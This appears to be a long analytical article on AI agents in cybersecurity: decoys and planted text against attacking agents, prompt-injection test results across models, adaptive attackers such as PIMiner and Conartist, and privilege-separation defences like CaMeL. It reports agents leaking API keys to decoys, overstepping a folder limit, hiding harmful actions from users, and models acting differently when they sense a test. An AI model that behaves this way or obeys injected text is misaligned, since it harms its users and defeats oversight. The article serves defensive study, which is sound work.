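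Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2024) had a similar idea at about the same time, in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*. Their approach exploits several weaknesses in language models, including their tendency to trust what they read and to follow one lead to the end before trying another. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes six strategies and 15 techniques, most of which involve no injected instructions. Their free tool, CHeaT, hides valuable files behind misdirection, plants false credentials designed for AI agents, and leads agents into loops. It protected all 11 of the practice machines they tested. Such machines come from hacking competitions and usually have one intended way in, so a single good trap can block the whole attack, whereas a company's network has many ways in.

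Pasquini has since moved away from injected instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) write in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist such instructions. Their new decoys require the agent to supply something before its request is granted, such as a written justification for needing credentials. About 90% of the time, the researchers could tell from the agent's answers which of 15 models was attacking. Identifying the model does not by itself stop the attack.

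### A hijacked testing tool

Penetration testers break into a client's systems with permission and report how they did it. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, studied what happens when a tester's AI agent inspects a hostile server. They used CAI, a free tool from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. Their server's web pages contained text meant to make CAI run a command that would give the server's owner control of the tester's machine.

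Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts worked, in about 20 seconds on average. CAI already marked server replies as data, but the researchers think this marking led the model to treat the text as trustworthy.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then built four layers of protection. CAI can run inside a disposable container, which limits the damage from a successful attack. Its web tools reject replies that match known attack patterns and label the rest more clearly. A third layer stops the agent from saving certain kinds of script, and a fourth checks the model's input and output, partly with another AI model. After these changes, none of the 140 attempts worked. However, the second test used the same 14 attacks as the first, so it is weak evidence that the protection would stop new ones. They call the protection fragile because any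 new model ability may open a way around it.

CAI later failed against a different trick. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight AI testing tools on a web application with one real flaw and one decoy. A model ran the decoy and adapted its replies to the agent's behaviour. If the agent kept probing, the decoy eventually asked for an API key, the secret that gives the agent access to its own model. CAI sent its key in five of six runs, although its instructions tell the model to check replies for malicious content. The paper assumes an agent working outside a sandbox, so CAI's container was presumably not in use.

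The decoy captured a key in 9 of 48 runs across all eight tools. The three tools that ran on Claude models never disclosed a key, because the models recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials. A tool called Strix was safe regardless of the model's judgement, because it runs its attack commands in a sandbox that cannot reach the key.

The decoy did less to protect the real application. Agents broke into it in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 of 48 with AgentTrap. More than half of that drop came from two tools running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weaker of the two DeepSeek models tested.

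### Tracebit's first study

The security company Tracebit, which sells canaries, got the idea of provoking refusals in attackers from malware that provokes them. Its *Context Bombs* (July 2026) describes tests of short texts on subjects that a model's guardrails block. Tracebit placed the text inside a canary, as the value of a stored secret. Reading the secret set off an alert, and in most cases the model or the company hosting it then refused to continue.

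Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had already listed this technique in their 2024 paper, under the name "Trigger Safeguards", although Tracebit believes it was the first to use it defensively. Tracebit's more useful contribution was to test the technique in the middle of long attacks. An agent has usually read tens of thousands of tokens before it reaches the secret, and Tracebit found that most texts that stop a model in a short conversation fail at that point.

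Tracebit tested five models in an imitation of a company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The account held about 300 resources, and mistakes in its settings opened ten routes of attack. Each agent started with a low-privilege key and instructions to explore, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and stay unnoticed. In each of the 152 runs, the account contained either no decoys or one trapped secret.

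| Outcome | No decoys | One trapped secret |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one of the ten routes | 91% of runs | 15% |
| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful attacker, went from gaining administrator access in 93% of runs to gaining it in none. Kimi K2.6, the least affected, completed a route in 22% of runs, down from 80%. Every run that completed a route also set off an alert.

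These effects are large, but each model had only about 15 runs per condition on average. An agent with an 18% success rate would still fail all 15 runs about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05), so zero successes for Opus does not mean that the text always stops it.

The study also didn't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy, because the trapped account had both and the comparison account had neither. A third group of runs with an ordinary canary and no text would have done so. The text was very probably responsible, since agents in Tracebit's other work routinely succeeded in accounts with ordinary canaries. Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* covers 951 earlier runs, in which agents that gained administrator access took 14 minutes on average. A canary warned the defender before that happened in 95.9% of those runs, but typically only eight minutes before.

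Opus was also an unusual attacker, because Tracebit ran it under Anthropic's exception for approved security work. For a criminal without that exception, Opus might have refused before reaching the secret. Tracebit could not test Anthropic's Fable because Fable's guardrails blocked the attacks from the start.

Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, raises the objection that the technique works only against agents with guardrails, and he expects more attackers to run their own models without them. Tracebit says it has not tested models with their guardrails removed. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July already had fewer restrictions than usual. An attacker whose model refuses can also switch to another, as Hugging Face's staff did.

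### Tracebit's second study

In October Tracebit published *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a larger study whose results do not depend on refusals. It extends the term "context bomb" from texts that trigger guardrails to a family of traps meant to mislead an agent. It reports 773 runs of up to two hours each, covering seven models and nine techniques. The agents again started with a low-privilege AWS identity, and Tracebit looked for evidence that they had completed any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges.

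Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs with only ordinary canaries in the account, and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine techniques added. The other 632 runs tested the techniques one at a time.

The most effective technique Tracebit describes was a fake penetration-test report, planted where an agent would find it, that labelled the account's real weak points as canaries. An agent trying to stay unnoticed has good reason to avoid canaries, so if it believed the report, it avoided the weak points it was looking for. Some agents stopped early and left easy targets alone. Across four of the models (GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek), the report alone reduced the number of runs reaching an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40.

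An earlier Tracebit finding helps explain this. Agents did less damage when their instructions warned them of possible deception (Cox 2026, *Context bombs*). Cox, Tracebit's co-founder, thought defenders could not exploit this because they do not write the attacker's instructions. But defenders can use a planted report to give the agent much the same warning and also tell it what to avoid.

The report also partly answers Schneier, since the deception it describes doesn't need a guardrail to work. GPT-5.6 Cyber, presumably OpenAI's more permissive version for approved security work, was one of the four models that left the real targets alone.

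Techniques that only wasted the agent's time gave much less protection. One led agents to spend time breaking layers of encryption. It raised the time GLM 5.3 took to reach its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but the model still reached it in all ten runs. Tracebit also advertises that the combined traps made each objective 23 times as expensive for the attacker. Most of that increase comes from agents reaching fewer objectives, since the model cost of a run rose only by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

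### The exception

With all nine techniques in place, a model Tracebit calls "Astra" still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Opus, 2 of 10 for GLM and none of 40 across the other four models. Tracebit doesn't identify the model further, but in October "Astra" presumably meant OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which according to AWS had crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability.

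The traps lengthened Astra's average run from 9 minutes to 81 and cut the objectives it completed per run from 2.4 to 1.1. The extra time would help a defender who responds to the first alert, although the 81 minutes include any work Astra did after reaching an objective.

Ten runs per model are too few for a firm ranking. If Astra and Opus were equally easy to mislead, a gap as large as 8 runs to 3 would appear about 7% of the time. But other evidence also suggests that more capable models are harder to mislead. Tracebit says it has found this, and in the AgentTrap study, the two tools that revealed their keys did so in all six runs on DeepSeek's weaker model and in three of six on its stronger one.

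The October finding is compatible with Tracebit's July report that the strongest agents "fall the hardest", although the two appear to conflict. The July texts worked by setting off guardrails, which happen to be strict in the most capable Western models. The October traps worked only if the model misjudged its surroundings, and a better model should do that less often.

### Why the two studies cannot be added together

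| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| What Tracebit planted | One text meant to cause a refusal | Nine kinds of trap, singly and together |
| Comparison account | No decoys | Ordinary canaries |
| Treatment of refusals | Counted as the defence working | Excluded from the results |
| Main result | Administrator access fell from 57% to 5% of runs | Runs reaching any objective fell from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70 |

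The treatment of refusals matters most. Suppose an agent makes ten runs in a trapped account. It refuses to continue in six, reaches its goal in two and fails in two. July's rule counts all ten runs, so the success rate is 20%. October's rule excludes the six refusals, so the same runs give a success rate of 2 in 4, or 50%.

The October rule for excluding runs suits a study of deception because it prevents a cautious model from making a weak trap look effective. However, Tracebit does not say how many runs it excluded or whether more of them came from the trapped accounts. The studies also used different versions of some models and different measures of success, so an average of their results would not describe either technique.

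### How far to trust the results

Tracebit has a strong interest in finding that decoys work. Its *Deception vs autonomous AI attackers* calls AI attackers "an existential threat" to companies like Tracebit, since agents can compare large amounts of data to pick out decoys that look wrong. Tracebit began selling the trapped canaries the same week it published the July study, according to its *New features context bomb canaries*. The company is open about its bias and has published the July texts, so other researchers can check them. Nobody appears to have repeated either study yet.

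The agents in the July study were told nothing about decoys, and the October study reports no test of warned agents. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of the field, where researchers often treat an attacker's ability to spot decoys as fixed. That ability can depend heavily on the agent's instructions. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that agents identified 97% of honeypots when told what to look for, and 19% otherwise. Cox's finding suggests that a warning may also make an agent more timid, so the net effect of a warning on an attack is uncertain.

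Studies also disagree about whether fixed traps work against modern agents. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, tested six common tactics against six models and found that fixed decoys influenced fewer than a fifth of an agent's first 20 steps on average. When they used a system that invents new decoy files as the agent explores, no agent broke into any of 15 real web applications, even with three attempts at each. Tracebit's fixed traps, however, sharply reduced successful attacks. Much of the difference may come from what the studies measured, because a false report that persuades an agent to give up decides the outcome while affecting very few steps.

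None of these studies involved a real intruder, though real intruders do use AI agents. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites Microsoft's account of a state-backed campaign that used an AI attack tool called ARTEX. There is still no public case in which planted text stopped a real intruder's agent.

### Fixing the flaw instead

Tracebit left the account's mistakes in place and asked how well traps could protect it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) compared setting a trap with fixing the flaw. He built a small web service that leaked a working key, told an agent where to look, and ran the agent 20 times under each of three conditions.

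| Condition | Runs in which the agent stole the records | Runs in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The service leaks a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| The leak is closed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| The leak is closed and a canary key takes its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All the prevention that the study could measure came from closing the leak. The canary added detection, which let the service block the intruder. In a separate test on Google's cloud, an alert from an ordinary honeypot led to a block within about 0.3 seconds, while all 100 of a legitimate user's requests went through. A defender who can respond that fast has less need to persuade the agent.

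Ghifiardi used small models and a single planted flaw, and his decoys contained no text meant to manipulate the agent. His comparison also favours fixing the flaw, because he knew where it was. Pasquini and colleagues designed Mantis for defenders who don't know which of their services are vulnerable. For those defenders, a trap may be the only thing that stops an intruder from reaching an undiscovered flaw.

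A decoy's position also matters. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the real leak, and the agent took the real key without looking at any of them. Tracebit's fake report partly avoids this problem because it can keep an agent away from a real target even if the agent never touches a decoy.

### Risks to the defender's own agents

Decoys depend on the assumption that legitimate users have no reason to touch them, which AI agents weaken. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the canary key, used that instead and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the bait and left it alone. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong evidence but not proof, and responding with a reversible measure, such as the 15-minute block his own system used.

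Text that stops an intruder's model can also stop the defender's. If a company uses Opus to review its cloud settings, the review could fail when the model reads a secret containing such text, just as weapons text in malware stopped scanners from returning an answer. Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect only models the company does not use. But a company that uses Opus would then have no such protection against an intruder who also uses Opus, the strongest attacker in the July study. Tracebit also argues that an intruder is more likely to read every secret, while a company's own agent usually fetches the one it needs. That is reasonable for troubleshooting, but an agent doing a security audit may read them all.

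The fake report carries a similar risk, although Tracebit does not report testing for it. A defender agent searching for weak settings could read the same report and skip the settings that are actually weak. The company would need to keep a trustworthy record of its decoys where an intruder could not read it.

### When is a trap an attack?

Mantis's passive mode acts on an intruder only through the replies of the defender's own machines, but its active mode gives the defender control of someone else's computer. Lawyers call this hacking back, and private companies in the United States generally may not do it, mainly because of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the chief federal law against hacking. Aspen Digital's *So you want to hack back* describes a blanket prohibition as the prevailing view. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* notes that Congress has twice declined to relax the rule, partly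 out of concern that victims would blame the wrong party.

The legal boundary is not always clear. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, distinguishes companies' lawful defence of their own networks from action on someone else's. Planted text that makes an agent stop or waste time falls into the first category. The AgentTrap decoy is harder to classify. It never entered the attacker's machine, because the agent sent the key itself, but a defender who then used the key would be using someone else's account. The lawyer John Carlin told Bloomberg Government, in *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, that beacons in stolen files, which reveal where the files went, are in a "grayer area". He thinks a beacon that causes damage looks more like traditional hacking back.

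It is also unsettled how the law treats text that leads an agent to do the damage itself. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that cybercrime law leaves a gap around indirect prompt injection. Its examples are criminal uses, but a defender who relied on the same gap would be taking a considerable risk. Pasquini and colleagues confined their counterattacks to isolated laboratory machines. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and his new co-authors say such methods are not generally applicable because they can count as hacking back.

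American policy is changing, but the change would not let a company switch on Mantis's active mode. On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on fighting cybercrime from abroad. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) contrasts it with the long-standing ban on hacking back. According to ComplexDiscovery, the new programme would let vetted companies hack foreign criminal networks under government control. At the time of that account, the programme was not yet publicly operational and no court had tested its legal basis.

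Even a lawful counterattack could reach the wrong people. Intruders often work through other people's computers that they have taken over, and Aspen Digital warns of damage to systems that played no part in the attack. An AI agent makes the attacker even harder to identify. In the Hugging Face intrusion, an automatic counterattack might have reached OpenAI's test machines before anyone knew whose they were.

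## How well do current models resist hostile text?

Researchers usually measure a model's resistance to hostile text by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. For models released in 2026, published rates run from zero to above 90%. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests. Some testers allow one attempt and others hundreds, and some let the attacker learn from each failure.

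### One attempt or many

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, so that one failure has no bearing on the next. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For a chance p and n attempts, the formula is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. Suppose the 1% is an average over ten tasks, one of which is hijacked in 10% of attempts and the other nine never. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will almost certainly have hijacked only the weak one, so the success rate is 10%, not the 63% expected from independent attempts. Learning can raise the rate instead, because an attacker who studies each failure may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

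The formula can be far off, as test results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), reports that when Opus operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached that level after about eight. No single number describes the model's resistance, because the rate also varied with safeguards and setting. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts, and in a restricted coding environment the attack never worked.

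A malware author who guesses which commercial model a company uses can buy access to it, test many texts in private and release only the one that worked. The company would then see a single attempt, but its risk would be closer to the success rate after many attempts.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

In a fixed test, researchers give every model the same prepared texts. This takes little work and makes models easy to compare, but a model can learn to resist familiar texts and still fail on new ones. An adaptive attacker rewrites the text in response to what the target does.

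Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested prepared and adaptive attacks on an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should not have sent any email. Prepared messages that falsely claimed permission got it to send an email in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had Claude write the hostile emails for 150 scenarios, with feedback after each failure and up to 45 attempts per scenario. These adaptive attacks succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios.

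Learning explains only part of the increase, because the attacking model's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker had also seen the assistant's instructions, which told the assistant to act on its own and not to ask the user whether to send. Asking would have given the assistant an easy way to avoid the attack. The 96.7% figure therefore applies to a well-informed attacker and an assistant that may not check with anyone, and it is a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.6 would fail elsewhere. The most successful emails also worked on other models without further rewriting, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

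### The 2026 competition

The broadest comparison of models comes from a public contest with human attackers. Gray Swan, an AI-security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The organisers built 41 scenarios in which an agent called tools, worked on code or operated a graphical interface. Four served as a trial round, so the rates for individual models cover the other 37.

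Claude Opus 4.5 resisted best, with 0.5% of attacks succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 8.5%. Participants beat Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13. If the 12,000 attempts on Opus had been spread evenly across scenarios and had all been equally likely to work, participants would have beaten it in about 30, so its weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science exam, but the attack success rate against Kimi was 4.8%, little more than half of Gemini's.

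In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer, so the headline success rates are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, while the more resistant models did so in roughly 1% to 3%. The rates of harmful action matter more for a defender agent with a shell, because telling the user about a command afterwards does not undo its effects.

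The rules otherwise favoured the attackers. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks, in which the attacker plants one text and the agent responds once, possibly using several tools. The contest did not test attackers who can reply to the agent. The researcher who talked an OpenClaw agent into resetting its own email account could do so. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and all 13 are now old.

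After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but no attack that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed test built from attacks that worked on weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

### What developers have reported since

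Developers often report low attack success rates for later models, but each company chooses its tests, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models. Anthropic says in its system card that Mythos 5, released in June 2026 along with Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. A summary of the card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) gives adaptive attacks on coding tasks a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

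Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is less favourable, describing Mythos 5 and its safeguards as less effective at blocking prompt injection. Simula's and Anthropic's accounts may both be right about different tests. Anthropic's summary places Mythos 5 between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety, so it did worse than one of them.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test included. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. It ran the agent tests without the safeguards it adds in its products, so the model may fail less often for customers.

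OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained to find prompt injections. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. When the hostile text was in material that the agent read, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The two rates come from different tests, so their ratio means little. But a defender agent mainly faces the second kind of attack, so the 0.05% rate alone would mislead a buyer.

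Models may also behave differently outside tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of Mythos 5.2's general behaviour, not its resistance to hostile text. In 43% of the audit records, internal signs linked the model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the same effect occurs in injection tests, a model that suspects a test might be more careful than one reading a real intruder's file.

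### What automated attackers achieve

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, an AI agent that attacks other agents and keeps written notes on what it learns. It practised on 40 cases, half of them from the March competition, against four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For each new case it selects the relevant notes, writes a hostile text, studies the result and tries again, up to ten times. The notes carry over to models it has never attacked, so it needs no retraining for a new target. The practice phase cost about $20 in fees for the target models, not counting the subscription used to run the attacker.

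On 21 other cases from the competition, PIMiner succeeded within ten attempts in 16 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 against GPT-5.1 and 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had practised on Sonnet but not on the other two. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in only one of the 21 cases, and in one of 30 from AgentDojo, an older collection of office, banking and travel tasks. These samples are small, so one success in 21 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 24%.

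Wang and colleagues point out that PIMiner's first attempt worked on Sonnet 4.5 in 28.6% of cases, while human attempts in the competition worked 1.0% of the time. This comparison overstates PIMiner's advantage, because the human rate includes every experiment by every participant, skilled or not, while PIMiner had notes from practicing on the same model. If each attempt had an independent 28.6% chance of working, PIMiner would have succeeded in about 97% of cases within ten attempts. It reached 42.9%, which again suggests that some cases were easy and others very hard.

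*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for a second system, tested on newer models. The attacker first works on a copy of the target agent, where it can see what the agent did and why it refused, then uses what it has learned against agents whose workings it cannot see. The main test had 576 cases in an isolated copy of OpenClaw, covering 80 ordinary user tasks such as handling email, databases and code. Each method compared had up to three attempts per case.

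| Model under attack | One plain hostile instruction | Several planned steps, written by hand | Conartist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 2.95% | 32.12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 5.56% | 22.92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 5.21% | 21.35% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 2.08% | 17.19% |

All four models would have scored perfectly on a test that used only plain instructions. Rong and colleagues counted a success only when records from the test environment confirmed that the attacker's goal had been met, so the rates do not depend on another model to judge the outcome. The attacker ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is far from the strongest model available, and a stronger one might do more damage.

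The agents often noticed something wrong. Of 185 successful attacks, 144 got past a security check that the agent had started on its own initiative. In one trial, an agent refused a suspicious request, but only after inspecting running programs and source code outside the folder it was supposed to stay in. Such overreach is a particular worry for defender agents, whose job is to investigate suspicious things. The remedy is mostly to set limits outside the model.

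Rong and colleagues also ran a smaller test of 24 cases, in which agents used an imitation of Reddit through the screen. Conartist succeeded in 16 cases against Qwen3.5-Plus and 4 against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet had an extra guardrail that checked each new screenshot and stopped the agent if the screenshot looked hostile. The guardrail probably prevented some attacks, but Sonnet completed only 41.67% of its users' tasks, and none when the hostile text was blatant. A guardrail that stops work whenever it detects hostile text would be close to useless to a malware analyst, for the same reason that refusals are.

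### When training for resistance backfires

Developers train models on examples of attacks to make them more resistant. This can make a model worse at related tasks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found this with SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary but an email falsely claimed permission for a reply, SecAlign sent the reply 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for ordinary Llama.

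SecAlign also sent more replies when the email made no false claim (85.1% against 49.8%), so it had become more likely to send email in general, not just easier to fool. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have taught it to resist the typical wording of attacks, or may have been based on a simpler setting in which outside text never justifies an action.

Another of their results matters more to a security team, because a defender agent that safely ignores an intruder's text but never mentions it still loses a piece of evidence. The researchers gave both models about 4,300 older, human-written attacks and asked for a summary that flagged anything suspicious. Neither model followed the attacks' instructions, so both had a perfect score by the usual measure, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%.

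SecAlign is a single model based on an older one, so it does not show that training usually backfires. In the competition, a model's resistance seemed to depend more on which company had trained it than on its general ability, which suggests that some training works quite well.

### The argument from context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no amount of training can remove the problem completely. They reject the usual view of prompt injection as an instruction hidden in data. For example, an agent that handles travel refunds might receive an email saying that the head of department has approved a payment. The email may contain no instruction, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether the statement is true.

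Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and under what permission it is shared. The same factors apply to an agent's actions. An attacker can make a false claim about any of them that would make the action right if it were true. An agent that ignores all such claims is safe from the false ones, but it also turns down people whose claims are genuine.

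Their proof compares two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In the first the action is right. In the second an attacker has faked the context, and the action is wrong. Since the agent cannot tell them apart, it must act with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of error is then p in the faked situation and 1 − p in the genuine one, and

p + (1 − p) = 1

so at least one of the two error rates is 50% or higher.

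The algebra is simple, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two situations look identical to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that such a pair exists in every deployment. If the agent can consult a trustworthy record of approvals, the situations look different and the theorem does not apply. The "always" in their title is therefore a forecast that agents will often meet claims they cannot check, and the theorem does not prove it.

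Where the assumption holds, the result rules out an agent that acts on every genuine claim and rejects every false one when it has only the claim itself to go on. This would apply to any reader, including a human analyst who has a forged note and no way to check it. By contrast, Pant and colleagues' proof concerned how a language model represents text, so it might not apply to a different kind of machine.

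Some agents can still fail less often than others. Suppose a triage agent receives 100 alerts, each with a note saying the activity was an authorised break-in test, and 90 of the notes are true and 10 are forged. If the agent can't check any of them, it can believe them all and close the alerts for 10 real intrusions, or believe none and escalate 90 harmless alerts. Now suppose it can check 80 of the notes against a schedule that intruders cannot alter, and the remaining 20 include 2 forgeries. If it escalates those 20, it misses no intrusions and escalates only 18 harmless alerts. The theorem holds for the unchecked notes in both cases, but the second case has far fewer of them.

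The paper's own experiments also show large differences between models and between instructions. In one, a colleague's email contained an authorised request and a second request, which the user had not approved, to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Some of the failures therefore came from vague instructions, which a user can fix. The experiment did not test whether a clear rule would stop an attacker, because nobody in it was trying to deceive the agents.

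### Tests set in security work

None of these large tests is set in a security team's daily work. The competition came closest, because some of its scenarios had an agent review pull requests or moderate content, and both jobs involve reading text from strangers. PIMiner's cases came from the competition and from ordinary office tasks. Conartist's settings include code repositories and system commands, but the hostile text there interferes with a user's normal task, whereas an agent that analyses malware or reads the logs of a break-in receives hostile text as its normal input.

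This difference could make a defender agent either safer or more exposed than the published rates suggest. An agent whose task is to examine a suspicious file has good reason to distrust the file's contents, and Claude's refusals of hackerbot-claw are consistent with this. But a defender agent also reads far more hostile text than most agents.

The large tests also mostly measure whether a model takes harmful actions, but an intruder may only need it to reach a wrong verdict. The smaller experiments on logs and malware described earlier do measure verdicts. A test that checked only for forbidden tool calls would have missed every false "benign" verdict that Choi and colleagues found.

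## What does separating privileges protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Even the most resistant models sometimes fail, so many designers assume hostile text will eventually mislead the model, and they try to limit the damage. The main method is privilege separation, which divides an agent so that the component that reads untrusted text cannot take consequential actions. This can stop a malware sample from getting a command run on the defender's network, but it does much less to stop the sample from passing as harmless.

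### From operating systems to language models

Operating systems have long separated privileges. A program that opens a downloaded file cannot write to the disk directly. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks whether the program has permission. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its job requires. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as a basis for its defence of AI agents. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) borrows another old idea, the capability, which is an unforgeable permission that a program must hold to use a file or a network connection.

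The programmer Simon Willison proposed a version of privilege separation for language models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* in April 2023. His design uses two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The privileged model, which has tools but reads only the user's request, asks for the email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it under a label such as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the label.
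3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and shows it to the user when the privileged model asks it to.

A hostile email can corrupt the summary, but it cannot make the privileged model delete the mailbox, because that model reads neither the email nor the summary. Willison makes one exception, for cases where the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

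He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary could also persuade the user to do something harmful by hand.

### CaMeL

Two years later Debenedetti and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, pointed out a further flaw and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the flaw with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says his address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never read the hostile text.

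In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads the notes. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted. Before the program sends the email, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow known recipients and require the user's approval for any others. Hostile text can still change the address, but the policy stops the email from going there automatically.

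Someone has to write and maintain those policies, which CaMeL's developers list as a limitation. They also worry that users will approve everything if asked too many questions, and Claude Code's users do approve nearly everything.

### What the protection costs

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, one of the task collections that PIMiner attacked. In later tests by other researchers, CaMeL completed much less useful work when its policy checks were on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With the checks off, which leaves only the split between the two models, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs on GPT-5.2 and 71% on MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% on each.

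The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but only 5 of 622 attacks had succeeded without them. Garby and colleagues explain that so few succeeded against the split alone because, in about two thirds of their combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan would never call. For example, if the user asks for a list of recent payments, the program has no step that sends money.

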